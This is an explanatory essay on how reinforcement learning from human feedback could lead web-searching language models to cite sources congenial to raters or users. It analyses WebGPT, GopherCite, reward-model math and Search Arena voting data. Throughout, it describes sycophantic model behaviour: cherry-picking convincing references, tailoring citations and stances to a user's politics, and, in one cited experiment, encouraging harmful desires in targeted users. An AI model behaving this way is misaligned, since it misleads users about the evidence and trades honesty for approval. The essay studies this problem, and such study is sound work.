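# How reward models could learn to cite sources congenial to raters

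## How human ratings train a model that cites sources

Many language models now answer questions by searching the web and citing the pages they use. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater, who may be a hired labeller or the user who asked, reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. Training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer that raters choose. Because raters judge an answer's sources and prose together, RLHF can affect both. If raters find sources from their own political side more convincing, this training may reward a model for choosing sources that match its audience's politics.

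Suppose two answers to the question of whether raising the minimum wage eliminates jobs both say that small increases eliminate few jobs and that large ones carry more risk. Each quotes a magazine article about the same study, one from *National Review*, which is conservative, and the other from *The Nation*, which is progressive. The evidence supports both answers equally, but a rater who trusts only one of the magazines may prefer the answer that quotes it. That choice goes into the training data without the reason for it.

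### From browsing to a score

WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, is old for the field but unusually well documented. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) connected OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to a text-only browser. The model could run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase on a page, or quote a passage. Each time it quoted something, the software stored the passage with the page's title and domain name. When the browsing stopped, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored passages.

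GPT-3 could not use this browser without training, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with it and trained the model to imitate them. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce answers much better than the demonstrators' own, so the researchers also gathered 21,548 comparisons, in which a rater read two answers, each with its references, and judged one better or both equal. About 98% of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

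The researchers used the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer with references and returns a single number, *r*. For two answers A and B to the same question, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is 50% if their scores are equal and about 73% if the first scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each answer. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

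If raters pick the *National Review* answer over its twin 55 times in 100, the best-fitting scores put it 0.2 points ahead, whatever the raters' reasons. A reward model can learn this gap only if it can tell the two answers apart. WebGPT's reward model had the information to do so, because its input included the titles and domains of the quoted pages.

Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of optimizing against the reward model. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. Reinforcement learning further trains the model to produce answers that score well, using the scores as reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. Raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for its answers after reinforcement learning. Combining the two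 methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

Each of the 64 attempts can be a separate browsing session that ends up on different websites, so picking the best answer can also mean picking among sets of sources. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 did so well partly because the system can visit many more sites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. They also found that the writing phase explained only slightly more of the variation in reward scores than the browsing phase did, which suggests that what the model found and quoted mattered nearly as much as how it wrote. So if raters prefer certain sources, that preference can affect the answers. The size of the effect depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes toward high-scoring answers. Under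 conditions that can be stated mathematically, more pressure turns a small lead in score into a large lead in how often a source appears.

### Why raters checked support and not truth

WebGPT's developers had it cite references to help raters judge its answers. Jacob Hilton, one of the developers, told the science writer Chris Patrick for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* that people struggle to tell whether a bare answer is true, and that if they cannot tell, they cannot give the feedback that would correct the model. An economist might spend a career studying whether minimum-wage rises cost jobs, but a rater can check in a minute whether a quoted paragraph says that they do, and raters are more likely to agree on what the paragraph says.

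WebGPT's raters did not have to do any research. Under the full procedure, they were asked to read each answer's references, rate the trustworthiness of any that the answer relied on, and mark how much support each claim had. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The raters then gave some narrower ratings and a final verdict on overall usefulness, for which the instructions put unsupported information first among the things to weigh. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

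Much depends on what a rater considers "reliable". A rater who distrusts *The Nation* can follow these instructions in good faith, mark its claims as unsupported, and choose the other answer on the most important criterion. The detailed criteria for trustworthiness were in a separate instruction document, and Nakano and colleagues describe rating sources as a difficult judgment call on which they did not expect universal agreement.

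The reward model learned only from raters' final verdict on each pair, with "much better" and "better" merged, and not directly from their trust ratings. That one verdict therefore had to reflect trust, clarity and usefulness. For most of the project, raters had to fill in the intermediate steps only 10% of the time. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but its accuracy did not improve significantly.

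In WebGPT's case this probably left little room for politics, since most people do not go to "Explain Like I'm Five" to argue about policy. But only 56 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, with five of them supplying about half, and the paper gives no information on their politics. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Different tastes in sources could account for some of the disagreement, but so could carelessness and answers of similar quality.

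Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) asked less of raters, telling them that "helpful" meant whatever answer they personally found more useful, which is close to inviting them to use their own taste. By contrast, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) is a long account of desired behaviour that the company intended as guidance for its researchers and labellers. Comparisons of cited answers also no longer come only from hired raters. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes on answers from models with web search.

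### What support leaves out

An answer's sources can fully support its claims and still be a lopsided selection of the evidence. Suppose there are ten good studies of the minimum wage, and three of them find heavy job losses. An answer that quotes one of those three has support for its claim. But a rater who reads only the cited study can't judge whether the choice was fair, because that depends on the nine studies the answer leaves out.

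GopherCite, a DeepMind system, also gave its raters and reward model no direct way to register what the system had passed over when it selected evidence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model to attach a verbatim quotation to each answer. They asked raters whether the answer was a plausible reply, whether the evidence supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. The instructions defined support by the rater's own reaction, requiring evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". The reward model, trained on 33,242 rated pairs, received only the selected quotation, not the rest of the document, so that it worked from the same material as the raters.

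The gap between support and truth was large. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to exploit common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A reader would catch that error, but Menick and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which an answer cites a study and the reader does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it.

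Nakano and colleagues had already warned that their training procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even where those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They thought that more capable models and more subjective questions would probably make the problem worse, and they suggested debate as a possible remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. In its post on WebGPT, OpenAI gave the same warning and added that there were "already signs of this happening". It also said that the model tends to reinforce users' existing beliefs.

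The WebGPT researchers had noticed that the model usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. To test this, they took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the researchers call this only suggestive, given the small sample. All three models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the larger models did so more strongly. The researchers found no clear effect of a question's stance on the position the answer took.

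Another limitation is that the experiment scored the accuracy and stance of the answers but did not compare their references across the three versions of a question. Even if the references had differed, the search engine would be the first explanation to consider. A search for why the government faked the moon landing is likely to return different pages from a search for the date of the landing, regardless of the reward model.

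The warning does not mention politics either. Nakano and colleagues worried about sources that labellers in general find convincing, and extending that worry to partisanship requires two more assumptions. The first is that people find congenial sources, those whose political leaning or usual conclusions match what they already believe, more convincing than other sources of the same quality. The second is that the model has some political cue, meaning anything in a prompt, profile or chat history from which it can infer the user's politics. WebGPT's data could hardly have taught a model to match sources to its reader, because contractors judged answers to questions that strangers had posted on Reddit, and the wording of a question carried little information about the contractor's politics. If the contractors had shared a taste in outlets, the model would probably have favoured the same outlets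 for everybody.

### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Favouring the same outlets for every user is a different fault from citing sources that flatter each user, and it helps to name the two separately. A list of a model's citations may not show which fault it has.

A model shows opinion sycophancy when it moves its stance closer to a view the user has stated or implied. For example, it might tell a union organiser that minimum-wage rises are harmless and a restaurant owner that they destroy jobs. This is opinion sycophancy whatever sources the model cites.

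Source-selection sycophancy is a shift in the cited sources toward those congenial to the user, whether or not the stance shifts too. The organiser and the restaurant owner might read the same sentence about jobs, with a citation to *The Nation* for the organiser and to *National Review* for the owner. Sources and stance will often shift together, since a different conclusion usually needs different evidence. A study that finds different citations under different conclusions therefore hasn't shown that the model would change its sources for the same claim.

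A model with a fixed slant towards certain sources favours them for every user. Nakano and colleagues found a similar slant in the text of WebGPT's answers. Of 64 answers the imitation-trained model gave to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 used the word "America" or "American" and only 4 focused on another named culture, although the question didn't hint at where the user lived. Newer models also have fixed preferences among sources. In one set of results in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), mostly about travel sites, every model favoured Booking.com and disfavoured Facebook and Reddit. A slant can also come from the search system, before the model chooses its sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that models given identical prompts cited different domains on different platforms, and attributed this mainly to the platforms' search systems.

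A good model should choose sources for relevance or authority, but doing so can itself produce a lean. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* also reports that cited pages generally come from higher-ranked domains than the search results as a whole. The paper interprets this as a preference for authoritative sources, although the ranking it used, Tranco, measures popularity, a rough stand-in for authority. Relevance can even make citations vary with the user's politics, because people on different sides ask different questions. Anyone who asks why conservatives oppose a higher minimum wage, including a progressive, should get conservative sources. Citations are suspect when they change with the political cue even though the question stays the same.

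## Why rewarding approval could favour sources a rater already trusts

Training on human approval could make a model's citations change with the user's politics even if no developer wants that. The argument has five premises:

1. Raters find congenial sources more convincing than other sources of the same quality.
2. This preference affects which answer they pick.
3. The reward model receives enough information about an answer's sources to learn the preference.
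4. The prompt contains a political cue, and the sources that raters prefer differ according to that cue.
5. The model already cites both kinds of source some of the time, and training pushes it toward answers with higher scores.

If all five hold, the trained model will tend to cite congenial sources more often than it did before.

To show that people favour congenial sources, researchers need to give them the same material under different outlets' names. Even if raters have this preference, it affects training only when they look at the sources and let them change which answer they choose. This is most likely when two answers are about equally good, because raters will usually choose an answer that is much clearer or more accurate, regardless of its sources.

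A reward model that, unlike WebGPT's, received only the prose, without links or outlet names, could at most learn phrasing associated with an outlet. For training to change which sources the language model cites, its citations must also vary to begin with. Training on scores makes an existing habit more common, but it can't reinforce quotes from *National Review* if the model never produces any.

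Without the political cue, the other four premises can produce only a fixed source slant.

### How a small preference grows

The formula that turned WebGPT's scores into probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to fit scores to comparisons. Rearranged, it gives the score difference that matches a given rate of preference, *P*:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}$$

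The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. It is zero when raters split evenly, 0.405 when 60% prefer A, and about 2.2 when 90% do.

Reinforcement learning balances the average score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the base model. The best possible balance has a known form. For a prompt *x*, the trained model gives answer *y* with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

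where π<sub>base</sub> is the base model's probability of giving that answer and *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures optimization pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty on drift. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 5. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that errors that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the trained one.

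Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out which behaviours become more common. Let *g* be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 gives the exact change in how often the feature appears on a given prompt:

$$\text{share after training} - \text{share before} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

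The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive if answers with the feature tend to get larger weights, *e*<sup>βr</sup>, than answers without it. This can be true even if the feature doesn't cause the higher reward.

Under Theorem 2, weak enough optimization pressure will make the feature more common if the feature covaries positively with the reward itself, on average across prompts. For a single prompt, this condition means that answers with the feature have a higher average reward than answers without it (a positive reward gap).

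Theorem 4 relates the reward gap to raters' preferences in mixed pairs, where one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. The log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the feature, averaged over all mixed pairs, have the same sign as the reward gap, and the proof shows that the two are equal. Pairs in which both answers have the feature don't matter, since a choice between two answers that both quote *National Review* doesn't show whether raters prefer *National Review* to *The Nation*. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a Bradley–Terry model that can match the raters' preferences exactly.

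Shapira and colleagues apply this analysis to agreement with users' false beliefs, and their measurements of real reward models also concern agreement. They do not extend the analysis to sources, but the theorems would hold for any yes-or-no feature of an answer, including whether it cites a congenial source. However, the theorems can't show that raters have the necessary preference for such sources.

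When a user holds a false belief, raters who value accuracy penalise agreement, so the reward gap depends on whether the preference for accuracy or for agreement is stronger. But accuracy gives raters no reason to prefer either of two magazines that report the same study equally well, so even a weak political preference could decide the comparison.

### The minimum-wage example in numbers

The two earlier answers about the minimum wage are identical except that one quotes *National Review* and the other *The Nation*. Suppose every rater leans left or right and picks the answer quoting the magazine closer to their politics 60% of the time. The 60% is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple.

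If half the raters lean each way, and their politics are unrelated to the prompts they judge, the *National Review* answer wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50% of its comparisons. The reward gap is then zero, and the reward model learns no partisan preference even though every rater has one.

The preferences cancel out because developers pool the ratings and leave the raters' identities out of the reward model's input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the ratings but is not in the input. They prove that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

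Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Suppose a third answer quotes the Congressional Budget Office, and each rater prefers it to the answer quoting the uncongenial magazine 58% of the time and to the one quoting the congenial magazine 48% of the time. In the evenly split pool, it beats each of the other two 53% of the time. A balanced pool of partisan raters could therefore steer a model toward sources that both sides find acceptable.

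Even with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, their preferences may not cancel out. If right-leaning raters picked their own magazine 70% of the time and left-leaning raters picked theirs 55% of the time, the *National Review* answer would win 57.5% of comparisons against *The Nation*. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model. One side could tilt the result by always voting for its own outlets.

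If 70% of the raters lean right, and each rater again picks the congenial magazine 60% of the time, the *National Review* answer wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.160. The gap is the same whoever asks, so training makes the model favour *National Review* for all users, including left-leaning ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hypothetical chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often to everyone, including the students who need it.

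Before training the reward model, a developer can also enlarge a majority's lead by keeping only the majority's choice on each comparison. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this. If 54% of raters prefer one option, a majority of three independent raters will choose it 56% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as the number of raters per comparison grows.

The result changes again under author-coupled rating, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Suppose the pool is evenly split, and each prompt contains a political cue that matches the writer's politics 80% of the time. On prompts with a right-leaning cue, the *National Review* answer wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of comparisons, for a reward gap of 0.241. On prompts with a left-leaning cue, it wins 44%, and the gap is −0.241. The mix of raters is the same as in the first pool,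 where their preferences cancelled out, but the reward model can now learn to match the magazine to the cue.

The effect on the trained model depends on β. If the base model quotes each magazine half the time, the formula gives these shares of answers quoting *National Review*:

| Raters | Prefer *National Review* | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, unrelated to the prompt | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
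| 70% right-leaning, unrelated to the prompt | 54% | 0.160 | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| Prompt authors, right-leaning cue | 56% | 0.241 | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| Prompt authors, left-leaning cue | 44% | −0.241 | 44% | 23% | 8% |

When β is 1, the model quotes each magazine exactly as often as raters prefer it. Any higher β exaggerates their preference. When β is 10, for example, the model quotes a magazine 92% of the time if raters prefer it 56% of the time. Because the cue is wrong for one user in five, only about 75% of users would then get the magazine from their own side. Most of the other 25% would be people the cue had misidentified.

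Best-of-n instead depends on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gap. If the two answers differed only in the magazine, best-of-64 would almost always choose the higher-scoring magazine, however small its lead. In practice, answers also differ in clarity, length and accuracy. If those differences gave the scores a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of one point, then with a gap of 0.241, best-of-64 would choose the congenial magazine about 64% of the time.

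### Four ways a user's politics could affect the reward

These cases have different outcomes because a reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity. Learning a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score does not solve this. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) explains that such a method still averages over raters and can't track who each one is. For citations to vary by user, the input must contain a political cue that correlates with the ratings.

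A user may supply that cue by stating an opinion or mentioning an identity, such as being a Republican. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats these as separate triggers because a model that knows only a user's identity must first infer the user's likely opinion. Stored information about the user can also be a cue. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in some models, although adding user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

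There are at least four ways in which such a cue could become connected to the ratings.

#### Users rate answers to their own questions

When people rate answers to their own prompts, a reward model can learn to link signs of a person's politics to the sources that person trusts, even if no rater is trying to please anyone else. For example, a restaurant owner might ask whether a higher minimum wage will hurt small businesses, then prefer the answer whose source seems more trustworthy to her. Her wording gives the reward model some information about her politics, and her rating shows which source she prefers.

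Shapira and colleagues make the related conjecture that raters who share a user's misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. This is most likely when the user and the rater are the same person, so the researchers expect author-coupled rating to produce more sycophantic reward models than rating by independent labellers. Their experiments do not compare the two kinds of rating.

In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. It also said the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. This explanation does not isolate the effect of users' ratings, and it concerns sycophancy in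 general, not citations.

An experiment with simulated users shows more clearly how a model can learn from such cues. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models. In one set of conversations, users described a harmful desire, such as wanting to use drugs. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement. Short character descriptions at the start of each conversation distinguished the two groups.

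Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The model could tell from the descriptions whom it was talking to, so averaging over the whole population did not protect the minority. In separate conversations about politics, the model inferred users' opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

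The experiment is evidence that training can connect a cue to a rating, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with real people. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward bad answers, and they gave every user in the drug conversations a character description. Real political cues are less consistent. In the minimum-wage example, a cue that was right only 60% of the time would reduce the preference from 56% to 52%.

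Williams and colleagues also explain why hired raters are usually less exposed to this problem. A model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have on average. The researchers note an exception for raters who hold the conversations themselves, since their messages can reveal something about them.

#### Raters choose what seems to suit the user

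Raters can reward a source congenial to the user even when they don't share the user's politics. If a prompt begins "As a conservative, I'd like to understand the minimum wage," a progressive rater might prefer the answer that quotes *National Review* because they expect the user to find it more helpful. Labelling instructions that define helpfulness from the user's point of view could encourage this.

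In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can appear helpful by assuming the user is right. Shapira and colleagues likewise suggest that raters may favour answers that feel supportive to the user, even when the raters do not share the user's belief. The same could happen with sources, though neither paper examines them.

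This could produce a stronger effect than author-coupled rating, because raters respond to the cue directly, whether or not it is accurate. If they choose the source that suits the stated user 60% of the time, the preference on those prompts is 60% rather than 56%. The reward gap rises to 0.405. From an even start with a β of 5, 88% of answers then cite the source that suits the stated user, compared with 77% in the author-coupled example.

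Raters could also discourage a model from tailoring its sources to the user. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that paid labellers have an incentive to follow the values they think their employers want. If labellers believe a developer wants neutral sources for everyone, they may mark down an answer that seems tailored to the user. If they believe the developer has a particular political leaning, their ratings may instead train the model to favour sources with that leaning for every user.

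#### The sources follow the stance

A reward model that favours agreement could also change which sources a model cites, even if it doesn't favour any source directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a preference for agreement in all five reward models it tested. An answer that tells the restaurant owner that minimum-wage rises destroy jobs will probably cite the economists and commentators who say so.

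Suppose that half of the base model's answers agree with the user, and that agreement adds 0.5 points to the reward. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers cite a congenial source, compared with 30% of the others. Training with a β of 5 then raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 92%, and the share of all answers that cite a congenial source from 55% to 76%.

Theorem 1 covers this case because it depends only on covariance. Congenial citations occur more often in high-scoring answers, so training makes them more common. By the definitions used so far, this counts as both opinion sycophancy and source-selection sycophancy. But the model has not separately learned to match outlets to users, so if its stance stayed the same, its sources would too. A developer could therefore fix the problem by no longer rewarding agreement, but not by removing outlet names from the reward model's input.

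#### The reward model is personalized

Some researchers train reward models to predict what a particular user will like. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that turns a person's past choices between pairs of answers into a written description of their preferences, which then guides the reward model. This gives the reward model some information about the rater's identity, which would otherwise be hidden context.

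The restaurant owner would no longer have to reveal her politics in her question. If her past choices showed that she tends to prefer answers quoting conservative magazines, the reward model could favour such answers on her next question. It could learn to do this from the outlets she tends to choose, without a category for politics. With a perfect record of each user's side, the gap in the example would be the full 0.405.

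The paper warns that personalized models will learn to "say what you, as the user, most want to hear", which could amplify sycophancy. It recommends pairing them with systems that check answers against strict ethical guidelines. Such a check would catch a harmful answer, but it could easily miss a citation to a respectable magazine, which looks unobjectionable unless someone compares it with the citations other users get.

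### Where the argument can fail

Training multiplies the odds that a source appears, so a source that starts out very rare will usually remain rare. If the base model quotes the congenial magazine in only 1% of answers, a gap of 0.241 with a β of 5 raises this to about 3%, whereas the same gap and β raised a 50% share to 77%. Even a β of 10 would raise the 1% only to about 10%. Shapira and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no features includes the share of answers with the feature multiplied by the share without it. This product is largest when the two shares are equal and zero when all or none of the answers have the feature. The search system may also rule out a source, since training can't make a model quote a page that its search never returns.

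Strong dislikes can also reverse the reward gap. Theorem 4 averages log-odds, so one near-certain loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of the answers with congenial sources quote ordinary outlets and beat the alternative 60% of the time. The remaining 10% quote a notorious hoax site and win only 1% of the time. Answers with congenial sources still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09. Under very weak pressure, training would therefore make congenial sources less common.

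That reversal may not last. In this example, once β exceeds about 0.1, the model drops the hoax site but more than makes up for it by quoting the ordinary congenial outlets more often. With a β of 1, the share of congenial sources rises from 50% to 57%. Someone who measures the average reward gap could therefore conclude that a model is safe when more training would make it worse.

Rare excellent answers can have the opposite effect. Suppose the gap is still 0.241, but one in every hundred answers with an uncongenial source also includes a superb review of all the minimum-wage studies and scores two points more than the rest. With a β of 1, congenial sources still rise from 50% to 54%. With a β of 5, they fall below 2%, because the trained model almost always gives the superb answer. Strong optimization can therefore favour quality over politics if raters value quality much more. But if equally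 good answers were available with congenial sources, political preference would again make the difference, and the share of congenial sources would return to 77%.

Bradley–Terry scores may also not fit the raters' preferences. The model requires log-odds to add up, so if A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 0.3, A must lead C by 0.5. A pool of people with different tastes can break this rule even if each person follows it. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favour one group of them by about 0.316, but the best-fitting scores give that group the lower average reward.

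Their Theorem 5 limits how much this can matter. If all actual and predicted preferences on mixed pairs lie between 40% and 60%, average log-odds of 0.241 guarantee a positive reward gap as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than 5.8 percentage points on average. If the preferences range from 10% to 90%, the average error must be below about 2.2 points. A reward model with larger errors might still favour congenial sources, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

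The theorems also assume unlimited data. Distinguishing a 56% preference from an even split takes roughly 280 comparisons, even if the answers in each pair differ only in their source. Few real pairs are that closely matched, and only some involve political questions, contrasting outlets and a usable cue. A training set of general questions might contain too few suitable comparisons for a reward model to learn the pattern, although the model could still learn to agree with users more broadly and apply that to political questions.

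Finally, many raters may not look at the sources. If only 30% of the raters in the author-coupled example looked at them, and the rest chose at random between the otherwise identical answers, the preference would fall from 56% to 51.8%. With a β of 5, the share of congenial citations would then be 59% instead of 77%. If no raters looked, their source preferences would have no direct effect on the reward. But they could still reward answers that agreed with them, and the sources would shift along with the stance.

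## What people's ratings of cited answers show

Research outside chatbots supports the premise that people find congenial sources more convincing. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked 1,500 American adults whether fictional scientists with elite credentials were trustworthy and knowledgeable experts. They kept each scientist's credentials the same but varied his conclusion about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. When the scientist called climate change an established risk, people with individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to do so. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change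 preference formation*, question whether results like these show bias, since people who only want to be accurate could reach the same judgments if they start with different beliefs about whom to trust.

Who is right about the motive matters little for training, since the reward model receives only the rater's verdict. A bigger problem is that Kahan and colleagues varied what the scientist concluded, not where the claim appeared. Their results suggest that a restaurant owner would think better of an economist who finds heavy job losses, but they don't show that she would prefer *National Review* to *The Nation* when both report the same finding. The participants also judged one expert at a time, whereas a rater comparing two answers has to consider their length, clarity and accuracy as well.

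### Votes from people who asked the questions

The votes in *Search Arena* are much more like training data. Between March and May 2025, users of a public website put questions to two anonymous models with web search, read the answers side by side, and could vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers released 24,069 conversations, about half with a vote. Users judged answers to their own questions, so this is author-coupled rating.

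The votes are noisy but not random. Three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

To find out what users rewarded, the researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, so that differences in length and number of citations could affect the log-odds of winning. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead on the normalized scale would give the longer answer a 58% chance of winning, or the one with more citations a 55% chance.

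The researchers then used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations and irrelevant ones had nearly the same association with users' votes, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes. But if users had been checking whether the cited pages supported the claims, irrelevant citations should have had a lower coefficient.

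Votes also varied with the type of source. Users were slightly more likely to choose answers that cited technology sites (0.073), community platforms and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Even the largest of these effects changes an answer's chance of beating an evenly matched one by less than two percentage points. Users may not have been reacting to the sources themselves, because an answer based on a Reddit thread will usually contain different information from one based on an encyclopedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for recent events.

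These results don't show whether raters prefer sources that share their politics, because the researchers put Fox News, Breitbart and the *New York Times* in the same category, "US news". A conservative's preference for Fox and a progressive's preference for the *Times* would both have counted as a preference for US news.

### No sign of a preference for left or right

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, separated those outlets. Of the 366,087 citations in the same dataset, 9% pointed to news sites. He scored each outlet's political leaning from −1 (shared mainly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mainly by Republicans), based on the party registration of more than 1.5 million Twitter users who shared links. Outlets below −0.33 counted as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. He also divided outlets into high and low quality, using ratings compiled from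 fact-checkers and other assessors.

The models came from three providers, and all of them cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning news:

| Provider | News among all citations | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning news | High-quality news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 7.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Nearly all the remaining news citations were to centrist outlets. OpenAI's models relied especially heavily on a few of these, and 35% of their news citations were to Reuters or the Associated Press.

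The tilt to the left remained when Yang controlled for the topic and purpose of the question, the user's country and the length of the answer. This looks like a fixed source slant. The votes in this dataset can't have caused it, because the models were already on the market and their developers had no early access to the data. Similar ratings collected elsewhere might have contributed. The search systems that supply the pages might have too, since earlier audits found that Google's ordinary search results also lean left.

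Yang tested users' preferences on 1,534 comparisons in which each answer cited at least one news outlet and the user picked a winner. He fitted a Bradley–Terry model with the length of each answer, its number of citations and the share of those citations that went to news, then added the political leaning and quality of the news outlets. Longer answers still won more often, but none of the coefficients for leaning or quality was statistically significant.

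This result counts against the argument, even though the setting should have favoured it. Real users judged answers to their own questions, and the statistical model was the kind developers use to turn votes into rewards. With 1,534 comparisons, the standard error for a feature unrelated to the others in the model is about 0.05 in log-odds. The analysis would therefore probably have detected an effect if a lead of one standard deviation in left-leaning citations had raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. There is no sign here that users as a group reward left-leaning outlets, so a reward model trained on these votes would have been unlikely to learn to favour such outlets for everyone.

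The lack of a detectable preference for high-quality outlets poses a different problem for the argument. Left-leaning and right-leaning users might want different outlets, but presumably most people on both sides want reliable ones, so some preference for quality should have appeared if users were paying attention to who published the information. Its absence is what we would expect if they weren't, although the preference would also be harder to detect because the models cited few low-quality outlets.

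### What the null result leaves open

If the voters were politically mixed, opposite preferences could have cancelled out, as in the evenly split pool described earlier. To test for this, a researcher would have to know each voter's politics and check whether the effect of an outlet's leaning depends on it. *Search Arena* recorded voters' countries, inferred from their IP addresses, but not their politics.

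Most of the questions also gave people little obvious reason to care about the politics of the sources cited. Yang sorted the questions into ten topics, including artificial intelligence, the stock market, diet, sport, song lyrics and battles between fictional characters. The topic most likely to include politics was "news updates".

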